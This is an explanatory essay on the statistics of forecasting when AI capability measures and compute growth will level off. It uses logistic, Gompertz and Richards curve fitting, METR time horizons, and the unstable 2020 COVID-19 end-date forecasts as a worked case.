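# Forecasting when AI capability and compute growth will level off from partial data

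## Logistic curves and the measures of AI growth

Forecasters often predict when progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will level off by fitting an S-shaped curve to past measurements of a growing quantity. They extend the curve into the future and read off the date when growth will be fastest and the date when it will practically end. Several researchers used this method on COVID-19 case counts in 2020, and others have since applied it to AI. The measurements form a partial series, meaning that they stop before growth levels off. The question is whether forecasters can get either date from a partial series.

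### The equation

The usual choice is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe a population with limited resources:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is the growing quantity, t is time, and K is the ceiling, which y approaches but never reaches. While y is far below K, it grows almost exponentially at rate r, with a doubling time of d = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. The inflection point is at date t0, when y is half of K and grows fastest in absolute terms.

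The equation for the speed of growth, dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), shows why logistic growth is fastest at half the ceiling. The part r·y is plain exponential growth, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling K that y has yet to fill. Multiplying by the bracket cuts exponential growth by 1% when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and by half when y is at half the ceiling. As y rises, r·y grows and the bracket shrinks, and their product peaks at y = K/2. In an epidemic, y is the number of cases so far, so the speed is the number of new cases per day. Luo (2020), in *When Will COVID-19 End?*, defines the inflection point as the peak of the bell-shaped curve of daily cases. Because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point and never quite reaches the ceiling, its remaining growth is slightly less than one doubling.

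### Why an epidemic roughly follows the curve

In a town that nobody enters or leaves and where people meet at random, the number of infections grows exponentially at first, because almost everyone can catch the disease and each case causes about the same number of further cases. But each infection leaves one fewer person who can still catch it. As this continues, more and more contacts are with people who are already ill or immune, and the spread slows.

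How closely this process matches a logistic curve depends on what happens after recovery. *Various Logistic Curves in SIS and SIR Models* (Shigemoto, 2022) begins with diseases such as norovirus, which people can catch again after recovering. If I is the infected share of the population, the susceptible share is 1 − I. Substituting this into the equation for new infections gives exactly the logistic equation, with a ceiling of (α − 1)/α, where α is the basic reproduction number, or how many people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

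The match is only approximate when recovery brings immunity, as in the standard SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed). The equation for the share of people ever infected then contains a logarithm. Shigemoto replaces the logarithm with the first two terms of its series and drops a small cubic term, which leaves a logistic equation with a ceiling of (2α − 2)/(2α − 1). This approximation is accurate only while few people have caught the disease, which holds throughout the epidemic if α is barely above 1. For α = 1.3, the formula gives a final share of about 38%, while a numerical solution of the full model gives 42%. For α = 2.5, the figures are 75% and 89%. The logistic formula therefore gives a ceiling that is somewhat too low even when the disease's constants are known exactly.

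A forecaster seldom knows them. Postnikov (2021), in *Reproducing country-wide COVID-19 dynamics can require the usage of a set*, points out that K depends on the reproduction number and on how many people the outbreak can reach, which is hard to estimate beforehand. A country is also less uniform than the imagined town. Postnikov fitted a single logistic curve to Spain's case count up to 1 July 2020, and it missed the recorded values by 6.7% on average. A sum of two logistic curves, one peaking in late March and the other in mid-April, missed by 1.7%. Russia's count up to August needed five curves. Each extra curve adds three adjustable parameters, so a better fit was to be expected, but regional records independently support using more than one curve. Madrid's daily cases show a separate, later outbreak that could not have been predicted from the earlier data. Postnikov attributes it to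 the disease moving into a different group of susceptible people. Each wave had its own ceiling, so the ceiling of one wave did not limit the total number of cases.

For AI to follow a logistic curve for the same reason an epidemic does, its growth would have to consume some finite stock and slow in proportion to the share consumed. That stock could be human-written training text, investors' money or electric power. Text is most like an epidemic's susceptible population, because its supply grows slowly and developers can use it up. Success attracts more money and power, so a ceiling set by either may rise as the curve approaches it. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, allow for this by modelling AI history as a series of logistic curves, in which one generation of technology runs into a bottleneck and a theoretical breakthrough starts the next.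 They estimate each curve's ceiling by fitting the model, and there is no independent count to check it against, whereas an epidemiologist can compare a fitted ceiling with the number of inhabitants.

People also deliberately change the course of an epidemic. Luo attributes the shape of the curve partly to individuals avoiding contact and governments locking down cities. Governments can lift lockdowns, which is one reason Luo re-estimated the curves every day. Investment and regulation could similarly speed up or slow AI growth.

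### What counts as the end

Because a logistic curve never reaches K, the equation contains no date at which growth stops. An end date exists only once someone names a share of the ceiling that is close enough. Solving the equation for the time at which y reaches a share p of K gives

t = t0 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / r

The table gives the wait after the inflection point in early doubling times, and also in months for a quantity that at first doubles every seven months.

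| Share of the ceiling | Wait after the inflection point | If d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 d | 22 months |
| 97% | 5.0 d | 35 months |
| 99% | 6.6 d | 46 months |
| 99.9% | 10.0 d | 70 months |

Moving the threshold from 90% to 99% thus postpones the end by two years without any change in the data or the curve. Luo reported three end dates for each country, for 97% of expected cases, 99%, and the last expected case, and called the choice "arbitrary in nature". Jin and colleagues divide the curve into stages by its standard deviation, σ = π/(r√3), and their last stage, saturation, ends 2σ after the inflection point. The curve is then at 97.4% of its ceiling, which is close to Luo's lowest threshold of 97%.

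The d in the table is the doubling time at the start of growth. By the inflection point, the proportional growth rate has fallen to half of r, so a forecaster who measures the doubling time there gets 2d. Using that value as d would make the estimate of the remaining wait twice as long as it should be.

The formula also relies on the logistic curve's symmetry. The curve takes as long to rise from 10% of its ceiling to 50% as from 50% to 90%, but real growth may slow down more gradually than it sped up. Merchant, in *CoViD-19 may not end as predicted by the SIR model*, objected to Luo's forecasts because case curves in Italy, Britain, the United States and elsewhere had long right-hand tails, so the real end could come much later than predicted. A forecaster can use an asymmetric curve instead, but must then estimate another parameter from the same data.

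### Four measures of AI growth

The forecasts concern four quantities, and only one of them has a ceiling by construction.

The 50% time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the times for the remainder, and let each model try every task about eight times. For each model they then fitted the chance of success as

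P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the horizon. The logistic function in this step relates success to task length and carries no assumption about how progress unfolds over the years. That assumption enters afterwards, when Kwa and colleagues draw a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

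The slope of the trend is more certain than the individual horizons. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons four to six times shorter but leaves the doubling time at 204 days. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, which is one doubling, or about seven months of growth. It also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to operate a computer by sight. Much of the error is common to all models and shifts the whole line up or down. The rest matters more for detecting a recent bend, because the evidence for one comes from the last few points. Tasks can be any length, so the horizon has no built-in ceiling, but a test suite with tasks of at most 30 hours cannot accurately measure a horizon of several weeks. METR has been adding tasks for this reason, and enlarged the suite from 170 to 228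 (METR, 2026).

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and that the model's score on the benchmark is a logistic function of the difference between them. It then looks for the levels that best fit all the scores at once. The index's zero and unit are conventions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale. The method sets no upper limit on the ECI.

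A benchmark score, by contrast, is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, so it cannot exceed 100%. K is therefore known in advance, and only r and t0 have to be estimated. But this ceiling comes from the test, not from a limit on capability. Under Epoch's formula, even if a model's capability rose at a perfectly steady pace, its scores on any one benchmark would follow an S-curve, rising slowly while the questions were too hard for it and slowly again once it could answer nearly all of them.

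Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. This count has no built-in upper limit, so only outside constraints can stop its growth, such as electricity, the price and supply of chips, or how long a developer is willing to let a training run last.

### The inflection point depends on the vertical axis

Training compute and time horizons have grown so much that their charts normally have a logarithmic vertical axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of a logistic curve on this axis is its proportional growth rate, r(1 − y/K). *Predictive Mathematical Models of the Short-Term and Long-Term Growth*, a work on COVID-19 forecasting, gives this expression as the main difference from exponential growth, where the rate stays constant. The slope keeps falling as y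 rises, so the logarithm of a logistic curve bends downward throughout and has no inflection point.

On a log plot, a logistic curve bends only slightly at first. At 10% of the ceiling, its slope is a tenth lower than it was initially, a change that factor-of-2 errors in the data can easily hide. The inflection point, at half the ceiling, is then only 3.2 doubling times away at the early growth rate. The slightness of the bend also makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data.

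Some forecasters instead fit the S-curve to the logarithm of the quantity, which is a different claim about how it grows. The curve's inflection point is then the time when doublings come fastest, and before that time the quantity grows faster than exponentially. The quantity itself has a later inflection point, which can be years away, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the number of doublings since GPT-2's 2-second horizon followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20, which corresponds to a horizon of about 580 hours, and that doublings took seven months each at their fastest. The logarithm would reach its inflection point at the tenth doubling, when the horizon was 34 minutes. The horizon measured in hours would keep accelerating for nearly eight more years, until it reached about 230 hours.

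The ECI has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Models' ECI scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of their time horizons, so a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. An S-curve fitted to the ECI is therefore comparable to one fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, and its inflection date gives little information about when the horizon in hours will grow fastest.

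Equal steps on a logarithmic time-horizon axis may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If models improved at a steady rate in terms of difficulty, their horizons would grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly after it. A curve fitted to those horizons could place an inflection point there even though the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

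## Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Even when a quantity follows a logistic curve, its early readings contain almost no information about the ceiling. Logistic curves with very different ceilings all look like the same exponential while they are far below those ceilings.

### The trade-off between ceiling and date

Well before the inflection point, the term exp(−r(t − t0)) in the logistic equation is much larger than the 1 beside it. Dropping the 1 leaves

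y(t) ≈ K·exp(r(t − t0)) = A·exp(rt), where A = K·exp(−r·t0)

The steepness of the data determines r, and their height determines A. The ceiling K and the inflection date t0 can't be determined separately because they appear only together, inside A, and a high ceiling with a late inflection point gives the same A as a low ceiling with an early one. Since t0 = (ln K − ln A)/r, each doubling of the assumed ceiling delays the inflection point by ln 2 / r, which is one doubling time. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, a ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point and every end date by 23 months, and a ceiling a thousand times higher delays them by 70 months.

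The date is thus much less sensitive than the ceiling. A thousandfold error in the ceiling moves the date by just under six years, which is tolerable for some purposes but not for predicting a specific year.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by writing the speed of growth as a growth term multiplied by a damping term. For the logistic curve, these are r·y and 1 − y/K. Early data help to estimate the growth term, but the ceiling and the inflection point depend on the damping term, which has little effect at that stage.

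### A test based on the growth rate

Early logistic growth is only approximately exponential, and the difference between the two curves gives information about the ceiling, K. The logistic curve divided by the exponential it started on is exactly 1 − y/K, so at a fraction f of its ceiling, the curve lies a fraction f below the exponential. Its proportional growth rate, r(1 − y/K), has fallen by the same fraction. At 4% of the ceiling, both effects are 4%, and a forecaster can detect them only if the errors in the data are smaller than that.

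Because growth slows as f rises, we can test any claim that a series has passed its inflection point, where f is one half, by checking whether doublings now take at least twice as long as they did at the start. More generally, f = 1 − (early doubling time)/(current doubling time). If doublings took seven months at first and take 8.75 months now, the series is at 20% of its ceiling.

The current doubling time here is calculated from the slope of the curve at one moment. A forecaster could instead measure the last full doubling before the inflection point, when the curve rises from a quarter of the ceiling to half. That gives 1.6 times the early doubling time, which is less than the slope gives at the inflection point because proportional growth was faster earlier in the interval.

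The test is better at refuting a claimed inflection point than at finding a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time of METR's horizons is 74 days wide, and estimates from only the early or only the late models would be even less certain. The test would probably detect a rise in the doubling time from their estimate of 207 days to 414, but it would miss a rise to 230, which is the increase a logistic curve shows by 10% of its ceiling.

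The test assumes a logistic curve fitted to the quantity itself. If the curve is fitted to the logarithm instead, any lengthening of the doubling time is a sign that the inflection point has passed.

### An example with three readings

A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so three perfect readings determine it completely. The online essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* starts from this fact and locates the difficulty in small errors, whose effect is easy to calculate. Take three readings at equal intervals and let u be the reciprocal of each, 1/y. The logistic equation then becomes

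u(t) = 1/K + (1/A)·exp(−rt)

The excess of u over 1/K shrinks by the same factor at each step, so (u1 − 1/K)² = (u0 − 1/K)(u2 − 1/K). Solving for the ceiling gives

1/K = (u0·u2 − u1²) / (u0 + u2 − 2·u1)

Readings of 10, 19.80 and 38.83 come from a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point 6.6 steps after the first reading. The table shows the result of changing only the last reading by 2%, both for these readings and for three from the middle of the same curve.

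| Readings | Error in last reading | Ceiling | Inflection point, in steps after first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 19.80, 38.83 | none | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 10, 19.80, 38.83 | −2% | 327 | 4.8 |
| 10, 19.80, 38.83 | +2% | no finite ceiling | none |
| 333, 500, 667 | none | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 333, 500, 667 | −2% | 897 | 0.7 |
| 333, 500, 667 | +2% | 1,143 | 1.4 |

A pure exponential through the first two readings, 10 and 19.80, would reach 39.21 at the third. The only evidence for a ceiling is that the actual reading is 38.83, about 1% lower. A 2% error can triple that gap or turn it into an excess, which would make the growth rate appear to rise, and that cannot happen on a logistic curve. Rounding the readings to two decimals, as printed here, is enough to change the formula's result from 1,000 to 1,007. Among the later readings, the shortfall from an exponential is far larger than the error,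 so the ceiling moves by less than 15%.

The false ceiling of 327 comes with slightly faster early growth, a doubling every 0.97 steps instead of every step. In his 1992 book *Prediction*, excerpted in the blog post *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), the physicist Theodore Modis reported the same pattern in thousands of simulated fits, where slower growth went with a higher ceiling.

The example also suggests one reason why fitted ceilings tend to be too low. If the error in the third early reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2% and +2%, half of all fits give a ceiling below 1,000, about a quarter give one above it, and the rest give none. A forecaster who discards the fits with no ceiling as failures keeps about twice as many low ceilings as high ones.

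### Simulated forecasts

Researchers have tested the method by generating data from a known curve, hiding the later part and trying to recover it. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports the largest such study. He and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the errors and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one in 90% of cases. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, states the rule more favourably, giving the confidence as 95% and the number of fits as 40,000.

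The rule is encouraging for a series that has reached its inflection point, but a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the data will seem to cover more of the curve than they do. In the three-reading example, the last early reading is 4% of the true ceiling but 12% of the false one. Sandberg and colleagues make this objection to a similar rule from COVID-19 forecasting, under which predictions count as reliable once the count passes a third of the ceiling. They would trust that rule only where independent evidence sets the ceiling. Debecker and Modis also drew their data from logistic curves, so their error margins leave out the risk that the real process follows some other curve.

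In studies of earlier data, the growth rate was much easier to recover than the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated logistic data from the early and middle periods gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) used simulated spheroids, which are small balls of cells. Twenty-two observations from the first five days identified the growth rate but showed only that the final size had to exceed the sizes already observed. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) found in *Predictability* that even error-free simulated data from the growing phase of an epidemic were compatible with widely different futures.

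Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion spreading from person to person and refitted a logistic curve as the outbreak proceeded. Until the true inflection point arrived, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, and early estimates of the ceiling tended to drift towards twice the current level. These are the same error, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. Fitting a logistic curve to early data therefore tends to produce a forecast that growth is peaking about now, whether or not it is.

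Modis likewise warns that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, and forecasters of product sales have found the same bias. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound, except when the process is strongly damped from the start, in which case the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound. Neither method gives a date when growth will end, and a lower bound on the ceiling gives only the earliest possible date.

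### Few points and shared errors

Simulations usually assume many readings with independent errors, but AI series are short and their errors are often correlated. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 models to work with, and successive models from one developer often share training data and methods. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, 26 readings are equivalent to about nine independent ones for estimating an average, using the standard approximation n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

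An error that affects all readings in the same proportion does little harm to the date, since doubling every reading doubles the fitted ceiling but leaves the inflection point where it was. Errors in a run of recent readings are more dangerous, because a few low values in a row at the end of a series look like the start of levelling off. A test suite whose hardest tasks are flawed could produce such a run, because the flaws would lower only the latest models' scores; earlier models would fail those tasks anyway. Later corrections can also change the data. When Modis returned to his curve for AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he found that some of the old values had changed by up to 80%.

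### Errors in hours or in percentages

Least squares, the usual method of fitting a curve, chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. If it is applied to the raw quantity, an error of eleven minutes counts the same for every model. In METR's data, eleven minutes is 10% of o3's horizon of 110 minutes, but several hundred times GPT-2's horizon of two seconds. The fit then depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly uses the early ones, which contain most of the information about r.

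Applying least squares to the logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight. This suits a measurement whose typical error is a factor of 2, and it lets the early models help determine the growth rate. A bend at the end then changes the fit much only if it is large compared with the scatter of the whole series. Fitting logarithms instead of raw values therefore affects both the ceiling and the apparent confidence in it. This choice matters in a Wharton School fit to METR's time horizons, which places their inflection point in 2025.

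Sandberg and colleagues note that errors of constant absolute size distort an estimate of the damping term more than errors of constant percentage do, because the estimate uses the ratio of the speed of growth to the level. Early in the series the level is small, so a constant error can be larger than the level itself.

### Cumulative counts and record-setting models

Epidemic forecasters often fit the logistic curve to the running total of cases. Each total includes the errors from all earlier days, so the errors in successive totals are strongly correlated, but least squares assumes that they are independent. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the effect of this on simulated 39-week outbreaks. They generated 500 data sets at each of three levels of measurement error and fitted an epidemic model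 to both weekly cases and running totals. Both fits gave estimates of the reproduction number that were about right on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

The practice was common during the West African Ebola epidemic. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares 16 published estimates of the reproduction number, and the typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower where researchers had used cumulative counts. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison alone does not prove that cumulative counts caused the narrower intervals, but King and colleagues' experiment supports that explanation.

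Running totals also inflate R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. A total can only rise, and any curve that rises with it accounts for most of the variation. Other steeply rising series have the same effect. For the early readings 10, 19.80 and 38.83, the false curve with a ceiling of 327 has an R² above 0.998, and an exponential with no ceiling has an even higher R². An R² near 1 is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has found the right ceiling.

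For some quantities, it is unclear whether to forecast the cumulative total or the amount per period. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. The quarterly fit assumes that revenue will settle at a steady level, while the cumulative fit assumes that sales will eventually fall toward zero. Modis preferred the cumulative forecast because he judged that Microsoft was filling a limited niche that might already be half full.

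A series that keeps only record-setting AI models can never fall, so it resembles a running total even though capability scores are not cumulative. Selecting records also favours models whose measurement errors happened to raise their scores. If ten equally capable models come out in the same month, and the error in each measured horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest measurement will on average be 0.77 doublings above the truth, or 70% too high. At seven months per doubling, real progress needs more than five months to catch up, and the record may stand for much of that time. This pause can look like a slowdown in a curve fitted to the records. If the overestimated model is the most recent one, it can instead hide a real slowdown. A change in how many models researchers test each year has a similar effect, because the highest of many scores tends to be inflated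 more than the highest of a few.

### Other S-curves

The logistic curve is one S-curve among several. In the Gompertz curve, y = K·exp(−b·exp(−ct)), the proportional growth rate falls from the beginning, and the inflection point comes at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%. The Richards curve adds a parameter a to the logistic equation:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − (y/K)^a)

With a = 1 this is the logistic curve. The family approaches the Gompertz curve when a is close to zero (with r suitably rescaled) and an exponential that stops abruptly at its ceiling when a is very large, as *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023) describes for models of tumour growth. The height of the inflection point, as a fraction of the ceiling, depends only on the shape parameter a, and is 67% when a = 4. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) gives this relation in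 equivalent form. The growth-rate test also changes, because the growth rate at the inflection point is r·a/(1 + a), which is 80% of r when a = 4.

In the three-reading example, the choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve can greatly change the forecast. Both curves pass exactly through the readings 10, 19.80 and 38.83, but the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point at step 6.6, while the Gompertz curve has a ceiling of about 10²² and an inflection point near step 270. For readings 333, 500 and 667, the inflection points differ by no more than a twentieth of a step, but the Gompertz curve has a ceiling of 1,346 and reaches 99% of it at step 14.4, whereas the logistic curve reaches 99% of its ceiling at step 7.6. Data from the middle of the curve can determine when growth is fastest and still leave the end date uncertain by a factor of two.

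Fits to real data show similar disagreement. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) reports fits of all three curves to the same record from Lady Musgrave Reef in Australia, with characteristic timescales of 712 days for the Gompertz curve, 400 for the logistic and 259 for the Richards.

Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, proved that perfect data determine all the parameters of the generalized logistic, Richards and Gompertz models. The difficulty within each family therefore comes from errors in the data rather than the mathematical form of the curves. But the proof takes the family as given. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves whose ceiling cannot be determined from even perfect early data, because they grow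 as a pure exponential up to half their ceiling and slow down only afterwards. Below half of the lowest ceiling under consideration, all of these curves coincide exactly. The growth-rate test would also fail on them, since the doubling time is unchanged up to the inflection point.

A close fit does not identify the curve family in practice either. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known curves and concluded that measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for choosing among models, a conclusion that Sandberg and colleagues quote. A forecaster needs some reason outside the data to expect symmetric slowing, such as a stock that growth uses up, just as an epidemic uses up susceptible people.

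### Later waves

A correct curve for one wave of growth can still give the wrong end date for growth as a whole, as Madrid's later outbreak showed. The 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore also had two peaks, and *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves* includes a fit in which a single logistic curve fails to reproduce them.

Sandberg and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which the later wave has already begun but is not yet visible. In their simulated population, 10% of people belong to one group and 90% to another, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. Two settings of the simulation produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged strongly. No method could have told them apart from those 18 days of case counts, because the early cases came mainly from the small group and the final total depended on the large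 one. They compare this to new technologies, whose first users may differ from the majority who determine how far the technology spreads.

### What a prior can repair

Bayesian forecasters start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the ceiling before they see the data, and then update it with the data. This improves on a single best fit because the prior can rule out ceilings that are impossible for reasons outside the data, such as more infections than inhabitants when nobody catches a disease twice. The method also gives a range of dates for the leveling off instead of one.

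But when early data leave the ceiling open, the updated distribution is roughly the prior with its lowest values cut off. Suppose a forecaster considers every order of magnitude between 10 and 10,000 times the current level equally likely for the ceiling, and the data are too noisy to reveal a bend. With a doubling time of seven months, the inflection point then lies between 22 and 93 months away, with nearly equal probability for each month. That range follows from the two limits the forecaster chose. Leaving out the upper limit would not make the calculation neutral, because updating a prior spread evenly over all ceilings gives no valid probability distribution. As the ceiling rises, the fit to the data approaches that of a pure exponential and stops getting worse, so the data never rule out the highest ceilings.

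Sandberg and colleagues took five readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last when the curve had reached 27%, and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. That standard deviation is larger than the curve's true height at the first three readings. Their prior spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, which improved to 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They warn that a single run is far less certain than these averages. The averages also depend heavily on the prior, which is easy to overlook. The prior's midpoint is the true ceiling, so a forecaster who ignored the data and always chose the midpoint would have been exactly right.

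A prior cannot correct the choice of curve either, unless it covers several families. If every candidate curve is logistic with a finite ceiling, every forecast will include an inflection point and a date when growth levels off, even when the data show no slowdown. To allow for continued exponential growth or a later wave of growth, the forecaster has to assign those possibilities probabilities from the start, and early data will do little to change them.

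## COVID-19 end dates forecast in 2020

On 18 April 2020, Jianxi Luo, who directed the Data-Driven Innovation Lab at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, opened a web page forecasting when the COVID-19 epidemic would end in each country. The page showed a fitted curve for every country, and the lab refitted the curves daily. Luo wrote that he had started out of curiosity about when the epidemic would end in Singapore, and that the page drew more than a million visitors in its first eight days. Several dated versions of the forecasts survive, so readers can see how wrong they were and how much they changed before anyone knew the outcome.

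### The fit behind the dates

Luo used the SIR model instead of a plain logistic curve. Its equations move N people from susceptible (S) to infectious (I) to removed (R), meaning recovered or dead:

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

Here β is the number of people an infectious person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, and 1/γ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The number of people infected so far is I + R. Luo's *Predictive Monitoring of COVID-19* (2020) explains that the three equations reduce to one equation for this total, so a single data series is enough to fit the model. Luo fitted it to confirmed cases from Our World in Data, using open-source code by Milan Batista.

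Thiagarajan (2020) reported in *SUTD researcher predicts when Covid-19 could end in S'pore & other countries* that the model took account of the number of susceptible people. But nobody had counted them, and anyone fitting the model to case numbers alone has to estimate the size of the susceptible group from the bend in the curve, just as they would estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve. Luo placed Italy's inflection point at 29 March, when the country had recorded about 100,000 cases among 60 million inhabitants. An SIR epidemic among 60 million people would not have slowed so early, even if the true number of infections had been ten times higher. The population size (N) that matched Italy's curve must therefore have been far smaller than Italy's actual population, and it did not correspond to any group an epidemiologist could have identified. Although the SIR model describes how an epidemic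 spreads, using it this way was close to simply fitting a curve.

Luo's end dates varied greatly with the threshold used (97% of expected cases, 99%, or the last expected case). On a logistic curve with ceiling K and growth rate r, the last case comes about ln K / r after the inflection point, compared with 3.5/r for 97% of cases. In an epidemic of a million cases, the last case therefore takes about four times as long to arrive. Luo's dates for the United States are close to this ratio, with 97% of cases reached 32 days after the inflection point and the last case 139 days after it.

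News outlets reported different thresholds for the end of the epidemic. DNA India (2020) reported that it might be 97% over in India by 21 May, while ThePrint's *India could see last of new Covid cases by July-end* gave 26 July for the last new case. Luo's 26 April version forecast that 97% of the world's cases would occur by 30 May and the last on 9 December. The December date led to headlines such as The Next Web's *AI model predicts the coronavirus pandemic will end in December* (2020).

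By 30 April, Luo was reporting only countries whose fit had an R² above 0.8 and a p-value below 0.001. The table of 26 April had covered 131 countries, more than twenty of them African, but htxt (2020), a South African technology site, found no African country among the forecasts when it described them in late April. The rule removed countries whose cases did not yet look like part of a bell-shaped curve, but a fit with a high R² could still give the wrong end date.

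### How far the dates moved

The table compares Luo's forecasts of 26 April with forecasts based on data up to 7 May, which Shabtab News (2020) reprinted from the broadcaster Al Arabiya. The last column gives the approximate number of new cases health authorities reported on the later of the two end dates.

| | 97% of cases, forecast of 26 April | Last case, forecast of 26 April | Last case, forecast of 7 May | Change | New cases reported that day |
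|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 30 May | 9 December | 5 January 2021 | 27 days later | 700,000 |
| United States | 12 May | 27 August | 22 October | 56 days later | 70,000 |
| Italy | 8 May | 25 August | 23 October | 59 days later | 19,000 |
| India | 22 May | 26 July | 19 October | 85 days later | 55,000 |
| United Kingdom | 16 May | 14 August | 30 September | 47 days later | 7,000 |

In eleven days, the expected end date for the United States moved 56 days further into the future, or about five days for every day that passed.

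Some of the movement in the forecast dates was noise. Human Resources Online (2020) published the forecasts of 27 April, one day after Luo's table. Indonesia's date for 97% of cases had moved three days earlier, to 4 June, and its last case ten days earlier, to 28 August. The last-case date is more sensitive because any error in the growth rate applies over a longer period. Forecasts can be unstable even when the series is nearly complete, as Australia's were. Using data up to 25 April, Luo wrote in his report of 26 April that Australia had passed 99% of its expected cases and would see its last around 22 June. The table in the same report, which used one more day of data, gave 23 May.

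The 97% dates were less volatile but also wrong. The United States had recorded about 1.4 million cases by 12 May, when 97% of its cases were predicted to have occurred, and about 20 million by the end of the year. A second wave explains only part of the error, because the first wave did not decline as the curve predicted. Daily cases never fell much below 20,000 in May and June. Merchant had warned of such long tails.

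In Australia, the first wave faded as forecast. But a larger outbreak began in Melbourne in June, and by the end of October the national total was about four times as high as in April. Luo's forecast for New Zealand was more accurate. He expected the last case on 10 May, and the country recorded only a handful of cases between then and the end of the month. It then had no known local transmission until August. However, New Zealand had already recorded over 97% of the cases he expected in total by the time of the forecast, so only the timing of the last few was left to predict. Its closed border also kept new infections out.

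Luo's forecasts for Singapore moved later, then earlier. Using data up to 21 April, he expected the inflection point on 1 May. Five days later, he expected it on 5 May, with 97% of cases by 4 June and the last case on 8 August. By 28 April, his new fit put the inflection point in the past. An undated version quoted by YugaTech, a Philippine technology site, forecast 97% of cases by 9 May and the last on 10 June. By 4 June, Singapore had actually recorded about 37,000 cases, less than two-thirds of its total for 2020.

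### Predictive monitoring

Luo did not regard these changes as failures. In his draft of 11 May, he called his approach "predictive monitoring" and wrote that he did not aim to make accurate predictions. He argued that a weather forecaster can treat tomorrow's weather as something people cannot change, but people who read an epidemic forecast can change the epidemic. When governments or individuals act differently, the old curve no longer applies and the refitted curve should give a new date. On this view, the change in the date is the useful information, because it may reveal a real change before anyone would notice it in the raw counts.

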